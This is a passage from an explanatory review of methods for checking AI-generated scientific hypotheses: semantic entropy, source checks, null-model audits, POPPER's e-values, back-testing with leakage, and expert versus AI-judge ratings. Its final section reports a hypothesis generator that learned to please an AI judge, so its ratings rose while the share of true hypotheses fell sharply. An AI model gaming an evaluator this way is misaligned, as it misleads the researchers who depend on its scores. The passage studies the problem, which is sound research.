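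Okonkwo and colleagues then shuffled the middle steps of the chains, keeping both ends fixed. Evidence proportionality fell from 2.81 to 2.01, but the novelty scores hardly changed. The stronger models had evidently been using the order of the steps. For a laboratory, the more worrying finding is that a hypothesis can make a better overall impression with less evidence behind it. HypoKG did not check whether the hypotheses were true, so it cannot show whether groundedness predicts truth as well for these models as it did for GPT-4o-mini.

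*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) provides some newer evidence on that question. The researchers' system used GPT-4.1 to propose general laws about AI research, either from memory or after reading up to 100 papers on the topic. They then compared the laws' predictions with papers from the following six months. When they asked for novel laws, the later evidence was favourable 61% of the time if the system had read papers and 34% if it had worked from memory. When they asked for accurate laws, the figures were 90% and 88%. Reading seems to help most when the model goes further beyond what it knows. But relevant later papers existed for only 121 of the 790 novel laws proposed after reading and 34 of the 799 proposed from memory, so most remain untested.

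### Asking the question again

Searching the literature takes time, and some facts are in papers that the software can't open. Farquhar and colleagues, who define confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, developed a method called semantic entropy that needs only the model. It measures how spread out the meanings of a model's answers are, ignoring differences in wording.

The software first asks the same question several times, letting the model choose its words partly at random. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together when the question is about the capital of France. Finally, it estimates the probability P(c) of each group c and computes

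SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where the sum runs over all the groups. If the model reveals how probable each of its words was, the software can add up the probabilities of the answers in a group. Otherwise it uses the fraction of answers that fell into the group, which works about as well.

Suppose a model answers the question "Which enzyme does this drug block?" ten times, naming enzyme A seven times, enzyme B twice and enzyme C once. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers named the same enzyme, however they were phrased, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each named a different one. A method that compared exact wording might give 2.30 in all three cases.

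One question in the original experiments was about STARD10, a protein that carries fats. One answer from LLaMA 2, a model from 2023, was that the protein inhibits a signalling pathway, another was that it shapes the cell's skeleton, and a third was that it regulates the shuffling of genes. Each answer sounds like a textbook sentence, and a reader who saw only one would have little reason to doubt it.

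When semantic entropy appeared in 2024, it was the best of the methods Farquhar and colleagues compared. They measured each method's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.691. Farquhar and colleagues estimated that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering the question once.

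Results with newer models are weaker. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on four small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.66. A score based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words in a single answer did better on all four models, and it needs much less computation. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the questions differed and Li and colleagues took five samples, while the original experiments took ten. Still, the figure of 0.79 may not apply to models in use today.

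### Old papers and new claims

Both checks work less well on a hypothesis than on an ordinary factual answer. A source check looks for published evidence that entails a claim. If earlier papers already entailed the hypothesis, it would be a known result or a deduction from known results. A hypothesis that goes beyond the existing evidence therefore fails the check by definition. The check can test the premises of the hypothesis, but not the inference from those premises to the conclusion.

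If a laboratory ranks hypotheses by their total score, this rewards padding them with established facts. In the liver example, deleting the invented mouse study would leave four claims, three of them supported, for a score of 75%. Every remaining premise would be sound, but the hypothesis would still miss an 80% threshold because the new conclusion counts against it. The model could pass the threshold by adding textbook facts about the liver. With 19 supported facts and the same new conclusion, the score would be 95%, even though the conclusion would be no more reliable than before.

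The errors that *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* reports among highly grounded hypotheses fit this pattern. In some, the model wrongly concluded that the pair was unrelated. In others, it only repeated or paraphrased the material it had received, so the hypothesis was well grounded but proposed nothing new.

A theoretical argument by Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, explains why better source checking cannot remove this difficulty. They divide the statements a model might produce into those it saw in training, a "frontier" of unseen but plausible candidates, and a vast remainder, almost all false. Discoveries come from the frontier, where the training data make a statement more likely than noise but don't settle whether it is true. If a candidate there has probability p of being true,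 the model should produce p/(1 − p) discoveries for every false statement there. That is one discovery per error at p = ½, and one per nine errors at p = 0.1.

Uzunoglu and colleagues call all those false statements hallucinations, including honest guesses that turn out wrong. Checking sources can expose evidence that a model invented for a candidate, but it can't identify which of the ten is true, because on this account the existing evidence does not contain the answer.

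### When answers should vary

Repeating the question has a different problem, because researchers who ask for hypotheses often want varied answers. If a model named ten different targets for one known drug, or ten different drugs for liver scarring, the semantic entropy would be 2.30 in both cases, but only the first would be a bad sign. A laboratory that selected brainstormed ideas for low entropy would keep those the model suggests every time, which are likely to be the most familiar.

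Repeating the question may still help in assessing hypotheses. Baseless statements far outnumber plausible ones, so Uzunoglu and colleagues expect any particular baseless statement to recur less often across many samples from a model. They use this to estimate how much of a model's new output falls outside the frontier. Such an estimate could help in choosing a model, but using it to reject a single hypothesis would be risky, since a rare suggestion could also be unusually original.

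The opposite failure occurs when a model makes the same error every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and school science questions, randomly sampled 15 answers to each, and separated the mistakes that a model made every time from those that changed. Semantic entropy detected the changing mistakes well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For the constant mistakes, its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. This is almost inevitable, because identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong.

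Larger models do not solve this. In the families that Tan and colleagues tested, changing mistakes became much rarer as models grew, while constant mistakes stayed about as common or increased slightly, so constant mistakes made up a growing share of the total. A laboratory whose model gives the same answer every time therefore has less reason to be reassured than it would with a smaller model that made mostly random errors.

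Asking a different model helps, at least on these questions. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Models may share more errors in research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that models trained on similar literature may reproduce the same consensus and errors, and a mistaken result that many papers repeat would probably mislead both models. Relying on a single model is riskier still. In *BioVerge*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that proposes biomedical hypotheses and then assesses them itself. If the same model does both jobs, its assessment could miss an error that it makes consistently.

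### Testing only the premises

The consistency test largely stops conflicting with variety if researchers apply it only to the premises. A model may reasonably propose ten different drugs, but it should not name a different target each time someone asks what one of those drugs does. Checking only the premises against sources would likewise avoid penalising a hypothesis for being new.

Farquhar and colleagues used a version of this procedure on biographies. They had GPT-4 write about 21 people with little coverage online, and extracted 150 factual claims from the results. For each claim, a model wrote questions to which the claim would be the answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of the new answers together with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. In the liver example,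 the software might ask "What happened to scarring in mice that received this drug?" and check whether the reported result changes.

It is probably best to ask about each premise in a fresh conversation. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that an unsupported claim in a long answer makes the next claim more likely to be unsupported. The increase was 8% for the smallest model and 71% for the largest, which had 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for later inventions than for the first. Once a model has written that a mouse study exists, it can describe the dose and the number of mice without much sign of uncertainty. In a fresh conversation, without the original text, those details should vary more from one answer to the next.

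Looking up a premise still gives stronger evidence than asking the model about it again. If a paper clearly supports the claim that the drug blocks the enzyme, it hardly matters that the model's answers vary. If no paper turns up and the answers vary, the premise is probably invented. A premise is hardest to judge when the model repeats it every time but no search can confirm it. It could be a fact that the search missed or an error the model makes consistently, so a second model or a human reader would have to look into it.

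Someone also has to decide which claims are premises. "The drug might reduce scarring" is the speculative step, so the checks should leave it alone. "The drug reduces scarring" is stated as fact, so a source check should treat it as a premise and find no support for it. Splitting the argument this way can therefore expose a guess presented as a finding, but only if the software that splits it keeps the word "might". If it shortens both sentences to the same claim, the checks will either penalise a guess that was labelled as one or miss a guess that was presented as a finding.

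Even a perfect check of the premises would miss evidence that the model didn't mention. The drug may block the enzyme, and the enzyme may be overactive in scarred livers, but another paper may show that patients who lack the enzyme develop scars anyway. Every premise would still pass both tests. Researchers would have to search for evidence against the conclusion to find that paper, which neither KnowHD nor semantic entropy does.

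## Can existing data test a hypothesis before a new experiment?

Data that researchers have already collected sometimes provide evidence against a hypothesis's conclusion, which checking its premises does not. Public databases hold measurements from thousands of earlier studies, and a hypothesis about a gene or a drug often predicts a pattern in these data. Looking for that pattern usually takes far less time than an experiment. Deciding how much a match proves is harder, because large datasets contain many patterns that arise by chance, and the AI system may have drawn its hypothesis from the same data.

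### Comparison with random genes

Kosmos is an AI system that searches the literature and analyses data on its own. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) audits three of its hypotheses about radiation using null models, which simulate the results that chance alone would give. Nusrat and Nusrat reconstructed each analysis, then repeated it thousands of times with randomly chosen genes in place of the ones Kosmos had picked. The empirical p-value is the share of random choices that did at least as well, and a small one means that luck is an unlikely explanation for the original result.

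One hypothesis from Kosmos was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes before irradiation would respond more strongly through p53, a protein that switches on other genes when DNA is damaged. Nusrat and Nusrat measured repair capacity by the average activity of five genes, and the response by the average change in nine genes that p53 controls. Across four cell lines, the correlation was −0.40, although the hypothesis predicted a positive one. Of 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6% gave a correlation at least as far from zero (empirical p = 0.756).

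Four cell lines are too few to refute this hypothesis, although Nusrat and Nusrat call it refuted. Their correlation depends only on how the lines rank, and four lines can rank in 24 orders. If every order were equally likely, a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur 2 times in 24, or about 8% of the time, so even perfect agreement would have missed the usual 5% threshold. The audit shows that these data did not support the hypothesis, but it may still be true.

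Another hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before irradiation would predict how strongly certain groups of other genes responded. In 16 breast cancer cell lines, OGT's correlation with its group was only 0.23, which 34.1% of random genes matched. CDO1's correlation was 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched (empirical p = 0.0039). Nusrat and Nusrat consider the CDO1 result a well-supported discovery that deserves laboratory study.

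The third was a 12-gene signature, a score meant to predict which prostate cancer patients would relapse after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. Among 248 patients, those with higher scores relapsed sooner (p = 0.007 in a conventional test). The comparison with 5,000 random signatures was less clear. The 12-gene signature ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of the random signatures, with a concordance index of 0.613, where guessing gives 0.5. But its hazard ratio, which measures how steeply the risk of relapse rises with the score, was 2.46, and 37% of the random signatures had an effect at least as large.

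Nusrat and Nusrat classed the signature as ambiguous. Many random sets of genes predict relapse to some extent, probably because they include genes that reflect how fast cells divide. The conventional test only checks for any relationship between a signature and relapse, so it can't show that these 12 genes predict relapse better than a random set would. The two comparisons may also disagree because the hazard ratio depends on the scale of the score. A signature that varies little between patients can have a large ratio by chance unless the analyst first puts all the scores on a common scale.

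The evidence for CDO1 is weaker than its p-value suggests, because Nusrat and Nusrat tested it on the dataset that Kosmos had already analysed, a limitation they acknowledge. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and 0.39% of them is 78, so if Kosmos searched them all for a strong correlation, it would have had dozens as good as CDO1 to choose from. Repeating the analysis would then show that Kosmos had calculated correctly, but not that the pattern would recur in other cells. Kosmos also drew on literature about metabolism and stress, so it may not have chosen CDO1 by correlation alone. An independent dataset would be a much better test. Reusing the data matters less when a hypothesis fails, because a hypothesis that can't beat chance even in the data that suggested it has little support.

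### Combining several tests

A single dataset rarely settles a hypothesis, so it makes sense to test several of the hypothesis's consequences. But each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a researcher runs five independent tests on a false hypothesis and counts as support any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

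*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of AI agents designed to control this risk. One agent works out something that existing data should show if the hypothesis is true. It sees the names of the tables and columns but not their contents, so it can't choose a test based on the result. Another agent writes and runs the analysis.

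Although the system is named after Karl Popper, it tries to refute the null hypothesis, for example that a gene has no effect on a certain immune signal, rather than the hypothesis itself. Each test therefore has to look for something that would be absent if the null hypothesis were true.

POPPER turns the result of each test into an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. If more than one in twenty e-values were 20 or higher under a true null hypothesis, those alone would bring the average above 1. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis only when the e-value reaches 20 will therefore reject a true one at most 5% of the time. For an error rate of α, the threshold is 1/α.

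Researchers can multiply the e-values from successive tests, even if they chose each test after seeing the earlier results. Suppose three tests give e-values of 3, 2.5 and 4. After two tests the product is 7.5, which is below the threshold of 20 for rejecting the null hypothesis. The third test raises it to 30, so the researchers can reject the null. If the third e-value had been 0.5, the product would have fallen to 3.75.

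POPPER calculates e-values from ordinary p-values with the formula e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. Its published example matches κ = ½, which makes e equal to 1/(2√p). The hypothesis in that example was that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal:

- ZAP70 showed no significant physical interaction with proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway. The p-value was 1, so the e-value was 0.5.
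- Its activity was correlated with that of genes in the pathway across tissues. The p-value of 0.0088 brought the product to 2.67.
- A test of genetic variants that affect ZAP70 activity produced no p-value. POPPER apparently counted this as a p-value of 1, which halved the product.
- Rare variants in ZAP70 were associated with immune traits. The p-value of 0.00047 brought the product to 30.78, enough to accept the hypothesis at a 5% error rate.

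Huang and colleagues evaluated POPPER at a permitted error rate of 10%. The true hypotheses were 86 published findings from six fields, plus two smaller sets about genes. The researchers created false ones by shuffling columns of the data, which destroys any real relationship. Depending on the set, POPPER accepted 8.2% to 10.3% of the false hypotheses and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Nine computational biologists had similar results on one of the gene sets but took almost ten times as long.

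Shuffled data may be too easy a test. ZAP70 is active mainly in certain immune cells, including the T cells that make interleukin-2, so its activity would probably correlate with the pathway across tissues even if it had no influence on interleukin-2. Shuffling removes misleading correlations like this one along with the real ones, so the measured error rate doesn't show how often they would lead POPPER to accept a false hypothesis. An AI judge screens out tests that seem irrelevant to the hypothesis, and without it the error rate on the interleukin-2 set rose from 8% to 34%.

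The mathematical guarantee also requires valid p-values, which AI agents often fail to produce. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 425 datasets, each with a question but no instructions about which statistical test to use. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the right yes-or-no conclusion 58.3% of the time, but only 30.5% of its answers also had a p-value close to the correct one. In one task, it identified a few extreme data points but still used a method that let them dominate the result, and it reported a relationship that a more suitable test did not find. Newer models may do better. Misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause of POPPER's failures, at 35.9%, while hallucination accounted for only 0.8%.

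Even with a 10% error rate, most accepted hypotheses can be false if few of those tested are true. Suppose POPPER tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and accepts 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It would accept 30 true hypotheses and 95 false ones, so about three quarters of those accepted would be false. Huang and colleagues leave control of this proportion, the false discovery rate, to future work. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) argues more broadly that research on AI scientists has not systematically assessed how reliable their findings are.

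### Looking for confirmation in later papers

In back-testing, researchers give a system only papers published before a cut-off date, ask it for hypotheses, and check whether later papers support them.

The idea of finding hypotheses in the literature goes back to 1986, when Don Swanson of the University of Chicago proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow sharply in the cold. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson analysed the titles of papers in two separate fields by hand. Patients with Raynaud's tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped together, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduced both, but nobody had connected the two findings.

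Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, reported that a clinical trial had supported the hypothesis. The full results, in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), were more limited. The researchers gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group had risen from 31 to 47 minutes, but the benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the researchers could no longer trigger attacks in 5 of the 11 on fish oil and 1 of the 9 on olive oil. If fish oil had no effect, at least five of these six patients would still be in the fish-oil group about 12% of the time by chance.

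A program that rediscovers Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's may still be of little practical use. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes software that ranked indirect links to Raynaud's. The software ranked fish oil 1,025th when it counted shared connections and 1,512th when it used a more elaborate measure. A laboratory working down either list would have had to test more than a thousand other ideas before reaching fish oil.

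*Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) back-tested a system called CKM on 50 topics, mostly in AI research. CKM started with papers from 2019 onwards, then read new ones in two-month batches through 2024 and wrote hypotheses after each batch. AI judges compared the hypotheses with papers from 2025 onwards and scored each match from 1 to 10, with 6 or higher counting as a hit. Another AI judge rated the novelty of each hypothesis without seeing the later papers.

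| Variant | Average novelty (out of 10) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| CKM-Lite, which updated its notes after each batch | 6.03 | 5.8% |
| CKM-Abstract, which read only abstracts | 6.25 | 4.0% |
| Batch, which read all the papers at once | 6.39 | 3.0% |
| CKM-Full, which also classified how each batch changed the field | 6.82 | 1.4% |

The variants with more novel hypotheses had fewer hits, but novelty itself may not explain CKM-Full's low hit rate. Tao and colleagues report almost no correlation between novelty and hit rate overall. Within CKM-Full, only 12 of 892 hypotheses were hits, and the published figures imply that about eight of those came from the more novel half. Tao and colleagues suggest that CKM-Full's hypotheses were more specific, often naming a method, a dataset and the size of the expected improvement, while the scoring favoured broad predictions that many later papers could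 partly match.

A hit also doesn't mean that anyone confirmed the hypothesis. One of CKM-Full's hits predicted that adopting the software engineering practice of writing tests before the program would reduce the number of hypotheses needing expensive experiments by at least 30%. The matching paper, which appeared 639 days later, described a method for generating research ideas that emphasised testability. The judge gave the pair 6.5 because the approaches were similar, but that similarity isn't evidence for the 30% reduction. No human experts checked the matches, so the hit rates mainly show how often an AI judge thought later researchers had pursued a similar idea.

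### Leaked answers

A back-test is unfair if the system has access to the later results. Withholding recent papers doesn't prevent this, because a language model's training data may include them. CKM's hypotheses dated January 2024 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released in 2025, so its training data probably included papers published in 2024. Comparing the hypotheses only with papers from 2025 onwards reduces the problem, and TruthHypo took its questions from recent papers for a similar reason. CKM-Full's average lead of 537 days over the matching papers is probably overstated, because it is counted from the hypotheses' nominal date.

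Search tools can leak answers too. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out that later material can get past a date filter when web page dates are unreliable. Telling a model to ignore everything after the cut-off doesn't work either, because the model can't reliably tell when a piece of its knowledge became available. The paper proposes software that checks the date of each claim in the model's reasoning and makes the model rewrite any answer that relies on later information.

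Even a small leak can greatly improve a score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studies event forecasts scored by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without the leak, and the event happens. Its error is 0.6², or 0.36. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

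Zhang and Stadie show that a common check for leakage, whether a model does better on events from before its training ended, can't distinguish leakage from the legitimate advantage of recent background knowledge. The check flagged four of five leading models on questions whose answers emerged only after their training, so the models couldn't have memorised them. A better method is to compare the model with an older one that can't have seen any of the answers, or to look for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the training cut-off. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models that the simpler check had flagged.

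POPPER has a similar weakness, although it tests hypotheses against data instead of later papers. Its guarantee assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data. A model trained on papers about a public database may encode patterns in that database even if its training data included none of the rows.

### Missing failures and untested ideas

Even without leakage, later papers are an incomplete record of what happened to a hypothesis. Suppose a system proposes 100 hypotheses, and other researchers test 20 of them and find that 5 succeed. They publish all 5 successes but only 3 of the failures. Dividing the successes by all the proposals gives a hit rate of 5%, and dividing them by the published tests gives 63%. The actual success rate in the tests was 25%, but readers can't calculate it from the papers.

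Published back-tests differ in which of these calculations they use. CKM-Lite's 5.8% is calculated over every hypothesis, including those that no later paper addressed. The 61% that Jansen and colleagues reported for novel laws is calculated over only the laws for which they found relevant later papers. The two figures are therefore weak evidence about which system is better.

Back-tests also favour hypotheses about subjects that researchers are already pursuing. CKM-Full's hit rate was 3.8% for hypotheses based on several independent papers reaching the same conclusion, and 0.8% for those that started from a contradiction. Both rates come from very few hits, but the difference is plausible, since the next step is easier to guess when a field agrees on its direction. Resolving a contradiction might be more valuable, but researchers may take longer to do so.

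Back-testing counts a true hypothesis as a miss if nobody has tested it yet. Swanson's idea would have failed a back-test in 1987 because the trial's first results did not appear until 1988. It would be fairer to report confirmed, contradicted and untested hypotheses separately, and to check the untested ones again after a few years.

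## Can experts or AI judges pick out the good hypotheses?

Many hypotheses can't be checked against existing data. A laboratory that has a hundred of these and can test only ten has to rely on judgement to choose which ones. Experts are slow and expensive, while an AI judge can score all hundred in minutes. Either way, the scores help only if higher-scoring hypotheses do better when tested, and few studies have followed hypotheses far enough to find out.

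### What scientists thought of AI hypotheses

The largest survey of expert opinion so far is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026). They collected 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and used a language model to extract the puzzle each paper addressed, the background facts and the authors' hypotheses. They discarded any puzzle or background that gave a hypothesis away, then asked 26 AI models to propose answers from the rest. One puzzle was why borrowers repay loans more reliably when they borrow as a group, with every member liable if one defaults, than when they borrow individually. The human hypothesis was that group members watch and pressure each other.

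Each author rated five AI hypotheses about their own paper's puzzle from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would be to adopt the idea. Of the roughly 112,000 scientists invited, 6,749 (6%) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. Bao and colleagues found no sign that respondents differed from other scientists in age, output, citations or earlier use of AI.

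The scientists' choices depended most on how likely they thought a hypothesis was to be true. With everything else equal, each extra point for probability raised their willingness to adopt a hypothesis by 0.31 points, compared with only 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Bao and colleagues interpret this as aversion to risk. The aversion was stronger in biology and medicine than in social science, perhaps because failed experiments are so expensive in those fields. Favoring probable hypotheses is also reasonable for a laboratory that can run only a few tests, although an unlikely hypothesis can be the better choice if the potential payoff is large enough.

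The scientists also preferred AI hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these as less novel but more likely to be true and easier to test, and were more willing to adopt them even after the analysis controlled for those ratings. Some of this preference may reflect knowledge rather than bias, because the scientists had usually tested their own hypothesis in the paper that presented it and so had data relevant to similar AI hypotheses. Highly cited scientists were slightly less willing to adopt AI hypotheses, especially in the social sciences, but rated their quality about the same as other scientists did.

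All 26 models proposed fewer null hypotheses, such as that a drug has no effect, than the human authors, who proposed few themselves. Models that reason at length before answering produced a wider range of ideas than ordinary chat models, but they also rarely proposed null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the training text, because journals publish few null results. The shortage matters to a laboratory with a long queue of ideas to test, since a null hypothesis that holds up can rule out many drugs at once. The share of medical and social science abstracts without any null claim had been falling for years, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The timing alone can't show that AI was the cause.

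Nobody tested the hypotheses, so a high probability rating shows only that a well-informed person thought the hypothesis was likely to be true, and some of the ideas the scientists dismissed may be true. The scientists also didn't rate any hypotheses by other people, so the survey can't show whether the AI models did better or worse than a colleague would have.

### AI judges compared with experts

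Bao and colleagues asked three AI judges to rate the same hypotheses on the same scale. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion. At 0.35, the judge's ratings account for only about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges also scored most hypotheses slightly above the middle of the scale, so their scores are little help to someone choosing ten out of a hundred.

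Choosing requires only a ranking, so Bao and colleagues also looked at pairs of hypotheses in which the scientist had rated one higher. The AI judges rated the same hypothesis higher only 30% to 55% of the time, partly because they often gave both the same score. When asked directly which of the two was better, the judges agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time. But their answers changed when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse.

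Standard measures of novelty did no better, and all were close to chance at identifying which of two hypotheses a scientist considered more novel. Some count the word combinations in a hypothesis that do not appear in the background text. Others measure how far the hypothesis is from that text in meaning, or how improbable its wording is according to a language model.

AI judges may also overrate ideas that other models wrote. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared AI-generated research questions with the questions behind real papers. AI judges consistently rated the generated questions as highly novel, and favoured them even more strongly in direct comparisons, but human experts disagreed. Many of the generated questions were narrow or stayed close to the source material, which the judges often overlooked unless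 asked about it specifically.

AI judges may perform poorly partly because of how people use them. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) reports that a score computed from a model's internal probabilities ranks hypotheses better than the verdict the model gives when asked. Verdicts can depend on the order and length of the hypotheses, and they tend to favour conventional ideas.

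Another remedy is to train a model on expert ratings. Bao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. In biology, the trained model picked the same hypothesis as a scientist 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. Results were similar in social science, but a version trained on the much smaller set of chemistry ratings reached only 48% for feasibility.

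For comparison, Bao and colleagues calculated that two reviewers of conference papers agree about which of two papers is better 61% of the time. That figure is based on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Because it describes conference reviewers judging finished papers, it is only a rough guide to how often two biologists would agree about a hypothesis. The trained model also received each scientist's own hypotheses as part of its input. Scientists rate ideas like their own as more probable and less novel, so some of the model's accuracy may come from measuring how closely a hypothesis resembles the scientist's own.

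Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, trained models on journals' publication decisions rather than on ratings. These models graded research pitches in management better than human experts did, and better than eleven leading models, which barely beat chance. A model trained this way learns what editors accept, so it could help a researcher who wants to publish, but it would also learn any mistakes that editors make regularly.

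### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Two linked studies compared expert ratings of research ideas with the results of pursuing them. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 natural language processing researchers each wrote an idea on a topic such as reducing factual errors in language models. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of the same topics, of which only about 5% were distinct, and ranked them in a tournament of paired comparisons, as Co-Scientist does. A language model then rewrote all the human and AI proposals in one style to hide their origin.

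The 79 expert reviewers did not know where the ideas came from, and across 298 reviews they rated the AI ideas as more novel on average than the human ones. They also rated the AI ideas as slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to establish that difference. One of the researchers separately chose 49 ideas from everything the agent had generated, and only 17 of them were among the 49 that the agent had selected with its own ranking.

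The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), randomly assigned 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing who had proposed the ideas. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
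|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

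The human ideas are a useful control. They also went from proposal to paper and from one group of reviewers to another, but their scores fell little except for the overall score. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random, so the fall in the AI ideas' scores isn't the drop that usually follows when people select the highest-scoring ideas. The quality of the work probably doesn't explain it either. Participants could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and reviewers rated both sets of projects about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Participants did spend more time on the human ideas, about 113 hours against 94, which may account for a little of the gap.

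The experiments mainly showed whether the methods worked. Until then, reviewers had to guess how effective an idea would be, and they overestimated the AI ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps the reasoning behind research projects, includes this contrast between guesses and results in its account of the study, and adds that reviewers apply stricter standards of rigour to finished work. A fluent proposal can describe a plausible method and a sensible experiment without showing how the method compares with existing ones, which is the information that matters most.

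Scores for proposals were in most cases only weakly correlated with scores for the finished projects, which is a serious problem for anyone using proposal scores to choose projects. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting as finished projects. Current models may well have better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, but they do not make the human experts who overrated its proposals any better at judging untested work.

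### When a system learns to please the judge

Even a mediocre judge might help if it did no worse than picking at random. The danger grows when developers use the judge's scores to improve the system that proposes hypotheses, because the system can learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Yang and Shi (2026) tested this in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, using hypotheses whose truth they could look up.

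Yang and Shi used two tables that already contained the measured performance of thousands of small neural networks. A hypothesis might be that replacing one component improves accuracy more when another component is present than when it is absent. They could check each hypothesis exactly, and only 11% to 14% of all the possible hypotheses were true.

An AI agent then revised the procedure for generating hypotheses over several rounds, keeping the versions that an AI judge rated highest for novelty and quality. The judge's ratings rose for all three models that Yang and Shi tested, on both tables, but the share of hypotheses that were true fell by between 46% and 68%. A researcher who saw only the ratings would have thought the system was improving. The size of the fall may not be typical, because it comes from a single optimised procedure.

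A different procedure, which came from a search that rewarded surprising claims only if they were true, did much better. Claude Sonnet wrote 30 hypotheses and, in a separate step, kept the 10 that it believed but expected other models to doubt. On one of the tables, this raised the share of true hypotheses from 79% to 83%. More of the kept hypotheses were also true than a panel of other models expected, and this surplus was larger by 1.77 hypotheses per run than when Sonnet simply wrote ten.

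The evidence for that gain is weaker than it looks, because many of the same hypotheses appeared across runs. Sonnet also doesn't seem to have followed its instructions. When Yang and Shi asked it separately how likely each claim was, it gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the claims it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had not. Its selection worked, then, but apparently for some reason other than the stated one. The experiment still suggests that an AI model can be useful for selecting hypotheses if developers have true answers to tune it on. Such answers are easy to get for a table of neural networks and much harder to get for drugs that treat liver scarring.

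### Judging a proposal and choosing the next experiment

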